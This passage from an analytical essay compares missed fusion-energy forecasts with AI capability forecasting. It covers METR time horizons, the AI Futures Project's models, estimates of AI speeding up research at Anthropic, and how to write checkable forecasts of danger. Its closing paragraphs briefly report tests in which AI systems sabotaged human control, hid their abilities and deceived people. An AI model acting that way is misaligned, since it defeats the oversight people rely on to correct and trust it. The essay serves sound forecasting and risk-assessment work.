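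Repeating a forecast of "years away" without saying when it was made can also postpone the predicted date, even if no forecaster has changed their mind. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* quotes Takeda, who co-founded a fusion company, as saying in May 2026 that scientists now believe fusion is 17.8 years away. That figure implied 2041 when the study was done three years earlier, but counting from May 2026 moves the date to 2044.

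### Problems with the numbers

At least 12 of the 45 publications only repeat the joke that fusion is always decades away. Takeda and colleagues counted these because they assumed that an author who quotes a number probably agrees with it. But one of them is a 2011 book that mentions the notion that fusion is always 50 years away to dispel it, and they recorded this as a forecast of 50 years. Another is a 2018 chapter that Takeda co-wrote. Jokes account for 11 of the 26 estimates of the wait for a commercial plant. In this sample, the wait in the joke was 50 years from 1996 to 2011, 40 years in 2014 and 2015, and 30 years from 2018, so part of the apparent growth in confidence comes from changes in the joke's wording.

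Some of the genuine forecasts have problems too. A publication from 2000 correctly put fusion "at least 25 years away", but the study treats this minimum as an expected wait of 25 years. The study also records a 20-year forecast from an article by Stephen Dean, a former US fusion official, that mentions a target of 2025. Dean (2004) explains in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that a government panel recommended this target around 1990, when it was about 35 years off. Only one of the waits for a demonstration plant dates from before 2000, so the 19.3-year wait for 1993, which produced the only failed date in the table, depends mostly on the shape of the curve.

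Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines, which show the expected wait falling by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one. Neither trend is statistically significant. If there were no real trend, lines at least this steep would appear in about 21% of samples for a demonstration plant and 17% for a commercial one. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two slopes, contradicting the next sentence and the table of results.) Even if the trends are real, the expected date of a demonstration plant still recedes by 7.5 years per decade, because the wait shortens by only 2.5 years for every 10 that pass.

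The curved fits are statistically significant, but they describe people's expectations and can't show whether those expectations were accurate. Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that their search wasn't systematic and that such statements often reflect opinion more than scientific assessment.

### Forecasts with dates

Individual forecasts are easier to judge. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints one from February 1968. The physicist David Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years, and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. His latest date was therefore about 2003, which was wrong by at least 23 years. Science News printed the forecast under the heading "Power within 30 years", which left out the first five years and Rose's caution.

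In December 1988, two researchers told Physics World that the next generation of experiments should achieve ignition, the point at which fusion reactions sustain themselves. One of them, Paul Thomas, worked on JET, a large European experiment. Windridge (2018) asked him about the prediction thirty years later, when no machine had yet achieved ignition. Thomas said people had underestimated both the scale of the work and the difficulty of funding it.

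### Was it the money?

Fusion researchers often blame the delays on funding. Paz-Soldan argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level" for decades. Budgets grew during the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsed after oil prices fell. Paz-Soldan directs a fusion research centre at Columbia University and so has an interest in larger budgets, but documents from the time support much of this account.

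The best of these is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which gives a different date for each of five levels of effort.

| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost until then (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | – |
| II. Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
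| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Level II, though slower, would have cost more overall than the faster levels III and IV because it paid for more years of laboratory operations. The dates depended on how much Congress spent each year, and it spent far too little to meet any of them. For 1990, the planners assumed $613 million under level II, in 1978 dollars. Dean, who chaired the planning committee, gives the actual budget for that year as $318 million. Consumer prices had roughly doubled since 1978, so the programme got about a quarter of what it needed. By 1997, when the budget was $225 million, the share was about a sixth.

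In 1980 Congress overwhelmingly approved a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant by about the end of the century. President Carter signed the law in October, but the energy crisis was ending and the government never carried it out. The panel that chose 2025 assumed that the budget would rise to $620 million by 1996. Congress instead cut it to $244 million, and an advisory committee then drew up a programme with no target date.

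The United States therefore never tried any of the programmes that came with a date. The dates were conditional forecasts whose condition was not met, like Jurkovic's coin toss if governments slow AI down. We can't count them as wrong, but we have no evidence that they were right either. According to the plan, its dates depend substantially on how optimistic the technical assumptions are.

Laser fusion offers a partial test of the funding defence, because the US nuclear weapons programme funded it much more generously. In 2004, Dean wrote that the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser then under construction in California, was aiming for ignition around 2010. The laser was running by 2009 but didn't achieve ignition until December 2022. Windridge thinks a lack of money delayed NIF too, but construction delays can't explain the 13 years after the laser was running. Better funding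 might have brought fusion power much closer without making the forecasts accurate.

To estimate the chance that fusion power would arrive by 1998, a forecaster also had to estimate the chance that Congress would pay for it. Suppose that in 1976 the chance of full funding for level III was 25%, and that the programme had a 50% chance of meeting its date with that funding and a 1% chance without it. The overall probability would then be about 13% (0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 1%), not the 50% a reader would get by ignoring the funding condition.

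General base rates already include the risk of losing funding, because the studies behind them counted projects that failed for that reason as well as for technical ones. Someone who had applied the 14 to 37% success rate for long-range technology forecasts to Rose's prediction or the 1998 date would have been usefully sceptical. But fusion is only one technology, so its missed dates are not independent of one another, and people cite it because it is late.

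### Four different finish lines

Forecasts of "fusion" can refer to at least four achievements, and only the first has happened:

- **Scientific gain.** The fuel releases more energy than the machine puts into it. Physicists write this as Q > 1, where Q is the ratio of the two. NIF did it in 2022 and, according to Gizmodo, had done it ten times by May 2026.
- **Net electricity.** The whole machine generates more electricity than it uses, after all the losses in its equipment.
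- **Power on the grid.** A plant delivers electricity to customers, perhaps briefly or at a loss.
- **A commercial plant.** It runs reliably for years and sells electricity at a competitive price.

The milestones in fusion are far apart. NIF fires its laser up to three times a day, while a laser fusion plant would need about ten shots a second, roughly 300,000 times as many. Even researchers mix up the milestones. Takeda and colleagues record a 2020 article as a forecast of electricity on the grid, but the article forecast a sustained fusion reaction, in 2035 at the earliest.

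Helion, the boldest company, has become less clear about its goal as its target dates approach. It first said that its Polaris prototype could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the stated goal is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which Polaris could achieve while using far more electricity than it produces. Helion said the term "net electricity" had caused confusion, though other fusion developers commonly use it.

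Helion has also removed from its website a prediction that Orion, its first commercial plant, will produce electricity by 2028. The company now promises "initial operations" that year without defining them. A company director said in the summer that Orion won't reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. The director also said that a contract with Microsoft requires the plant to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of that year, but it is unclear whether the plant must also supply electricity. Two physicists published papers this year questioning whether Helion's approach can work at all. Helion replies that its design recovers energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

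Commonwealth Fusion Systems has set a goal that is easier to check. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), posted on the company's blog in late August, said that its test machine, SPARC, would start "in coming months" and later reach Q > 1. SPARC is designed to allow Q above 10, which leaves a wide margin over that goal. But Q > 1 is only scientific gain, and the company plans to supply electricity from a later machine. Its chief executive told G20 representatives that this could begin in the early 2030s, according to *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (IANS, 2026).

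World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) reports that 71% of 56 fusion companies expect a fusion plant to deliver power to the grid "by the 2030s". Guo (2026), in *全球核聚变产业一年融资近45亿美元，加速筹备商业化*, says the same group expects this in the early 2030s, which could make the forecast several years earlier.

The trend in these surveys depends on the starting year. *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Physics World, 2026) reports that confidence has grown since 2021, when just over two-thirds of companies expected fusion electricity in the 2030s. But *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey* (Jones, 2025) reports that over three-quarters expected it by the end of the 2030s, so confidence may have slipped slightly since 2025. Different companies answered each year, and they all need investors to believe in fusion.

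### How far AI resembles fusion

After about 75 years without a fusion power plant, Laplace's rule gives a 5% chance of one by the end of 2030, the same as for human-level AI. A forecaster who wants to distinguish their chances has to look at how each technology develops.

The clearest difference between fusion and AI is that companies can sell unfinished AI, whereas a reactor that almost works produces no electricity to sell. Fusion has therefore depended on governments and, recently, on investors. Private investment in fusion grew from $60 million in 2001–05 to $9.8 billion in 2021–25, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid*. The industry raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026. At their July rate of $100 billion a year, OpenAI and Anthropic take in that much revenue about every 16 days. AI companies still need outside investment,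 but they are less likely to suffer the kind of budget collapse that made the 1976 dates irrelevant.

AI developers can also learn from their mistakes much faster than fusion researchers can. Turchi points out that engineers used to tell the same 30-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. He thinks frequent, quick rounds of testing helped, and that fusion machines may be too large and expensive for this. In 2018, for example, the planners of ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, hoped to switch it on in 2025, some 40 years after the project began as an idea. AI is much more like electric propulsion in this respect, because companies release new models every few months and can measure many of their abilities within days.

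However, frequent measurement doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the final goal. Over about two decades, according to Dean, fusion researchers improved the confinement of hot fuel several million-fold, and they knew roughly what level a reactor would need. But they still had no power plant, because one also requires materials that survive years of radiation, a supply of the rare fuel tritium, and equipment that works together reliably. AI forecasters are worse off in one way, since nobody knows which benchmark score, if any, would mean that AI can replace human researchers or overpower people.

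Physical construction slows AI less than it slows fusion. AI companies need huge data centres, but builders already know how to make them, and a finished model can be copied to many computers at once. The fusion analogy fits better when a forecast requires building new machines. Fusion's history is therefore more relevant to a prediction that robots will run most factories by 2030 than to a prediction that AI will write most software by then.

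It is easier to agree on what counts as success in fusion than in human-level AI, because a meter can show whether a plant produces net electricity and human-level AI has no such test. But Helion's new wording shows that even a measurable goal can become vague when a company has a deadline to meet.

The analogy is weakest for forecasts of harm. As Dean notes, fusion research quickly produced the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952. A bomb only has to release its energy once, while a power plant must contain the reaction, run for years and compete on price. An AI system could likewise be dangerous without being reliable or profitable. The delays in fusion power are therefore reasonable evidence that useful technologies can take much longer than their developers expect, but poor evidence that harmful uses will be equally late. The bomb is an imperfect precedent too,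 because governments built it deliberately, whereas many warnings about AI concern systems that act against their makers' wishes.

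## Forecasting AI capability from trends

Base rates put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030 at about 1% to about 40%, so a forecaster needs evidence about AI itself to narrow the range. Bayes' rule shows how far that evidence should move a forecast. The forecaster converts the base rate into odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if human-level AI will arrive by 2030 divided by the chance of seeing the same evidence if human-level AI won't.

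Suppose AI can already finish programming tasks that take a person a week. A forecaster might think this evidence 60% likely if human-level AI is at most four years away and 10% likely otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 6. A base rate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 19, or 24%. The same evidence would raise a base rate of 1% to 6% and one of 28% to 70%, so the choice of reference class still matters a great deal.

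Longer tasks, higher test scores and rising revenue all result from better models, so they aren't independent evidence, and neither were the four benchmark results in the 2022 tournament. Someone who treats them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, multiplies the odds by 216 and raises a 5% probability to 92%. The 40% at the top of the range shouldn't be adjusted for these trends at all, because it started from the AI Futures Project's prediction for 2027, which already uses such evidence.

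### How METR measures the time horizon

Many capability forecasts start from METR's time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the method. People with the right expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. They nearly always succeed at the shortest ones and usually fail at the longest, so METR can fit a curve to each system's results. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

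chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% time horizon and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is for people. A system with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes, and it can't necessarily do everything an employee does in a day and a half.

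The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

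The recent figures are much less precise than the early ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. It is wide because the model had solved most of METR's tasks, few of the remaining ones were very long, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for those. In November METR added much longer tasks, but it has to estimate how long people would take.

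### One projection with two doubling times

METR first estimated that the horizon doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* compares this with the trend among newer models, a doubling about every 3.5 months. The table starts both trends at 40 hours in November 2026 and counts 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 1 week | 1 week |
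| End of 2027 | 3.6 weeks | 13 weeks |
| End of 2028 | 12 weeks | 2.8 years |
| End of 2029 | 39 weeks | 30 years |
| End of 2030 | 2.6 years | 328 years |

By the end of 2030 the two projections differ by a factor of 128. Even changing the doubling time from 3.5 months to the newer estimate of 3.6 lowers the higher projection from 328 years to about 250. Nobody could check a projection like this directly, because a project that long would keep 80 people busy for four years.

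The dates at which AI reaches a given horizon are much less sensitive. Suppose AI can automate AI research once its horizon is one working year. The slow trend reaches that in early 2030 and the fast one in mid-2028. An error in the starting point matters even less. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is half a week, each date is one doubling time later.

The main uncertainties are which horizon would be enough and whether METR's tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates of METR's horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If the factor of 33 stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or one and a half to three years. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal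 horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, which would lengthen the delay. He extrapolated his estimates of METR's horizon from an index of test scores, so errors in them could account for part of the gap.

Other tests also show AI doing worse on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI employees do, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

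### Scores with a ceiling

Most benchmark scores can't go below 0 or above 100%, so they tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A straight line fitted to the early part of the curve predicts too little progress, and one fitted to the middle soon predicts scores above 100%.

Because a score can't exceed 100%, forecasters often extend the trend in its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. AI scored 2% on FrontierMath at the end of 2024 and 40% a year later. A straight line through those scores gives about 69% for September 2026. In log-odds, the score rose from −3.9 to −0.4, and another nine months at that rate brings it to 2.2, which corresponds to 90%. The actual score was 94%. One example can't show that the method always works, and faulty questions can make the highest achievable score lower than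 100%.

It is also hard to tell whether AI is still improving when scores are near a benchmark's maximum. At 94%, a slightly better model and a much better one could get nearly the same result. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has no fixed maximum. Using this index and three other measures, Epoch AI found that progress clearly sped up around the 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It warns that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

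### How one input spoiled a forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report is the best-known forecast of the early 2020s. She used several comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. She measured this in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. She then estimated when developers could afford that much, and arrived at a date in the 2050s.

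Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with later data. She was roughly right about spending and chip prices, but she expected software to become 30% more efficient each year, and it improved by about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

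A simplified calculation shows how much the software estimate mattered. If AI in 2020 needed a trillion times more effective compute to reach human level, getting there would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year. Correcting only the software estimate raises growth to about 8.3-fold a year and shortens the time to 13 years. Correcting the other estimates too shortens it to 12. Cotra's full calculation was more complicated and gave later dates. When John Crox put updated growth figures into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, the date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

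Cotra had written that she spent less time on software progress than on any other main input. She based her figure mainly on a study of image recognition, where much of the easy progress had already happened, and adjusted it to be more cautious. The report let readers change the inputs, but it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggested that this was partly because the model used single values for important inputs instead of ranges.

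### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's current model also tracks effective compute, but it lets AI speed up the research that produces better AI. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The later milestones are, in order, the Superhuman AI Researcher, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks), and superintelligence.

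The hardest part is estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The model originally based this estimate on METR's time horizon. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues called that method's weaknesses "huge", since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other anchors for the estimate.

The anchor they trust most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one, the part of the speed-up that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. If the present uplift is u, the required uplift is U and the doubling time is d, the wait is

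d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of 21 months from August 2026. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds only less than four months to the wait. The present uplift matters much more, as the next table shows with his other two estimates unchanged.

| Present uplift | Where it comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
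|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Within the 1.04 to 1.2 that METR found in a study | October 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in an April survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

METR thinks its study's figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff surveys probably give figures that are too high. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that such a survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Lifland and colleagues point out that a constant bias would distort the level of uplift more than its growth.

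The third anchor is revenue. The leading company's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and extending that relationship gives a guess at how much an AI company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure but depends on many things besides capability. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth speeds up even if neither company grows any faster than before.

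Each author chooses how much weight to give the three anchors, and the model combines the results. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him "basically the same answer, independently". But he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors concede they may have unconsciously picked values that fit their existing views.

They also adjust the model's output by hand. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, because doing so improved his forecast with an earlier model. Brendan Halstead thought the model's estimates were overconfident and cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. All their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

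AI Futures Project's forecasts changed considerably in a year. In December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model had. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

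### What critics say about the models

The most detailed criticism concerns the older model, which the project published with *AI 2027* in 2025. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that the authors had largely assumed the shape of the curve that produced their early dates. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. Those times add up to a finite total. If the first doubling takes d months, infinitely many doublings take

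d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10d.

If the first doubling takes 3.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than three years. If it takes seven months, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than six years. A curve like this produces an early date from almost any starting point. It can't easily be distinguished from ordinary exponential growth with only a few years of data, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of judgement.

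Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication, accepted some of its points and promised changes, but disagreed about method. When another critic complained that the result barely depended on the length of tasks AI could already do, he replied that the medians in the critic's own graph ranged from 2027 to 2035. He also noted that later versions of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave roughly a 25 to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. The team maintained that its forecast was the best available and invited others to make a better one.

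The newer model has a similar weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this model has 33 parameters, and that the one controlling whether horizon growth speeds up could by itself move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight. The August change partly answers this criticism, because the calculation from coding uplift depends much less on that assumption. But the calculation depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well.

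### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the forecasts more than anything else this year. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

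The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean some of the acceleration isn't real, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

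METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

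The acceleration would have been easy to miss from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that progress in public models fits a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a return to the old rate. Data on internal models rule out that pattern. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

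Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published the forecasts that prompted Shlegeris's warning. They calculated that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast and used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
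| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the degree to which AI has automated Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| A small model by Davidson of AI improving its own software | 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of them use data from one company. The February date needs particular caution because it relies on the very few simulations that had shown so large a speed-up by November. If METR's estimate is right, the model may be wrong in ways that affect those simulations too. The forecasters looked for the reason but couldn't reach a strong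 conclusion. Also requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives a later date.

### The LEAP panel's slower timelines

LEAP asked forecasters in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires an AI system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

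This demanding definition and the survey's closing six months before METR's finding don't fully explain why the panel's dates differ from the AI Futures Project's. The panel's forecasts of the time horizon suggest that many members weren't extending the trend. The median expert expected AI to be able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. Reaching eight hours from there takes 1.4 doublings, which is about five months on the fast trend and ten on the slow one. Someone who expects it to take until 2030 needs a reason to think progress will slow sharply.

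### Why the trend might break

The main argument for faster progress is that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that software progress must become two to three times faster for overall progress to double without faster growth in compute. For example, if compute and software each previously contributed one unit a year, software would have to contribute three for the total to rise from two to four.

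Better software needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, so making software progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra writes that if the process compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

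This chain depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another. Thomas Kwa, of METR, argues that writing much more code wouldn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount, though some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half deciding what to try and interpreting results. If AI makes coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the same work takes 55% of the time, so research becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double its speed. METR's judgement tasks suggest that AI is still weakest at the other half. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but badly for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

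Progress could also slow if training compute grows less quickly. It has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, or 168-fold over four years. If that continues and chips become 40% more cost-effective each year, developers who spend $1 billion on a training run today would need about $44 billion for its equivalent at the end of 2030. Revenue has grown faster than that, so money may not be the first limit, but chip factories and power stations take years to build however much a company can pay. Some of the past growth came from longer training runs, which developers can't keep extending. The AI Futures Project expects growth in both training compute and human research labour to slow. Training data could also become scarce. The project's model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms, and Lifland guesses that treating data separately would make his dates somewhat later.

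The growth figures also give a rough idea of the size of such a break. If training compute stopped growing and software kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale that is 46% of the old pace, so a doubling time of 3.5 months would become about 7.5 months. A halt in compute growth would therefore roughly cancel a twofold speed-up from AI. It would probably slow progress even more in practice, because researchers also need compute for experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

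### What a capability forecast has to contain

A calibrated forecast starts with a quantity that somebody will measure, for example "the 50% time horizon of the best public model at the end of 2027, on METR's November 2026 tasks". The word "public" matters because companies' internal models are ahead of the ones they release. The forecaster should also say what happens to the forecast if METR changes its tasks, as it has just done.

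The forecast then needs a full distribution, because a single date or score doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. For example, Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. GPT-6 Astra's result, a work week, is at the top of that range. It was therefore surprising but not extremely so, which a reader couldn't tell from the median alone.

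The distribution should include explicit probabilities that the trend will speed up and that it will slow down. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.5 months, a 25% chance that a shortage of compute slows the doubling time to seven months, and a 20% chance that automated research shortens it to two months. A horizon of one week in November 2026 would then grow to 13 weeks, 3.6 weeks or 1.8 years, respectively, by the end of 2027. The median is 13 weeks, and the 80% range runs from 3.6 weeks to 1.8 years.

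That range is probably still too narrow. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, ran an online survey of forecasts about AI progress and found that respondents were generally overconfident. Forecasters who have kept a record can measure their overconfidence and correct for it. If only 60% of past outcomes fell inside someone's 80% ranges, those ranges should have been about 1.5 times as wide, assuming a bell-shaped distribution (an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations each way and a 60% range 0.84). For a quantity that grows exponentially, the range should be widened on a logarithmic scale. In the example, this widens the range to between about two weeks and about five years. Even this range gives less than a 10% chance that the best public model at the end of 2027 will still have a time horizon of one week.

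## Writing a forecast of danger that can be checked

A capability forecast becomes a danger forecast when someone adds the chance that the capability leads to harm. Forecasters have had little practice at this step because no large AI disaster has happened yet, whereas new benchmark results appear every few weeks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as "still in its infancy" and short of data on harm that AI has caused. It also points out that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what models can do without measuring the resulting risk.

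Nuclear engineers have estimated such risks since 1975, when an American study of reactor safety split a major accident into smaller failures and gave each a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, explains why this method doesn't transfer easily to AI. The method relies on engineers being able to list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. AI systems have too many uses for such a list, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts don't agree on what that is.

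### From capability to harm

A simple formula by Wisakanto and colleagues, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes, multiplies three things: the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. A forecast that also covers AI systems acting on their own needs four steps after the capability arrives:

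1. People deploy the system with enough freedom to do damage.
2. The system pursues a harmful aim, or people use it for one.
3. Safeguards and human responses fail.
4. The harm reaches the scale that the forecast names.

Deployment is the easiest of these to observe, at least once a product is on sale. But companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and outsiders see little of that use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared private information about how they used and monitored them. The companies could redact details, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its judgements.

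Evidence about harmful aims comes mostly from tests where researchers have seen AI systems sabotage human control, hide their abilities and deceive people. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that most studies cover one such behaviour in one setting. Nobody yet knows which combination of these behaviours would show that a system is close to escaping control.

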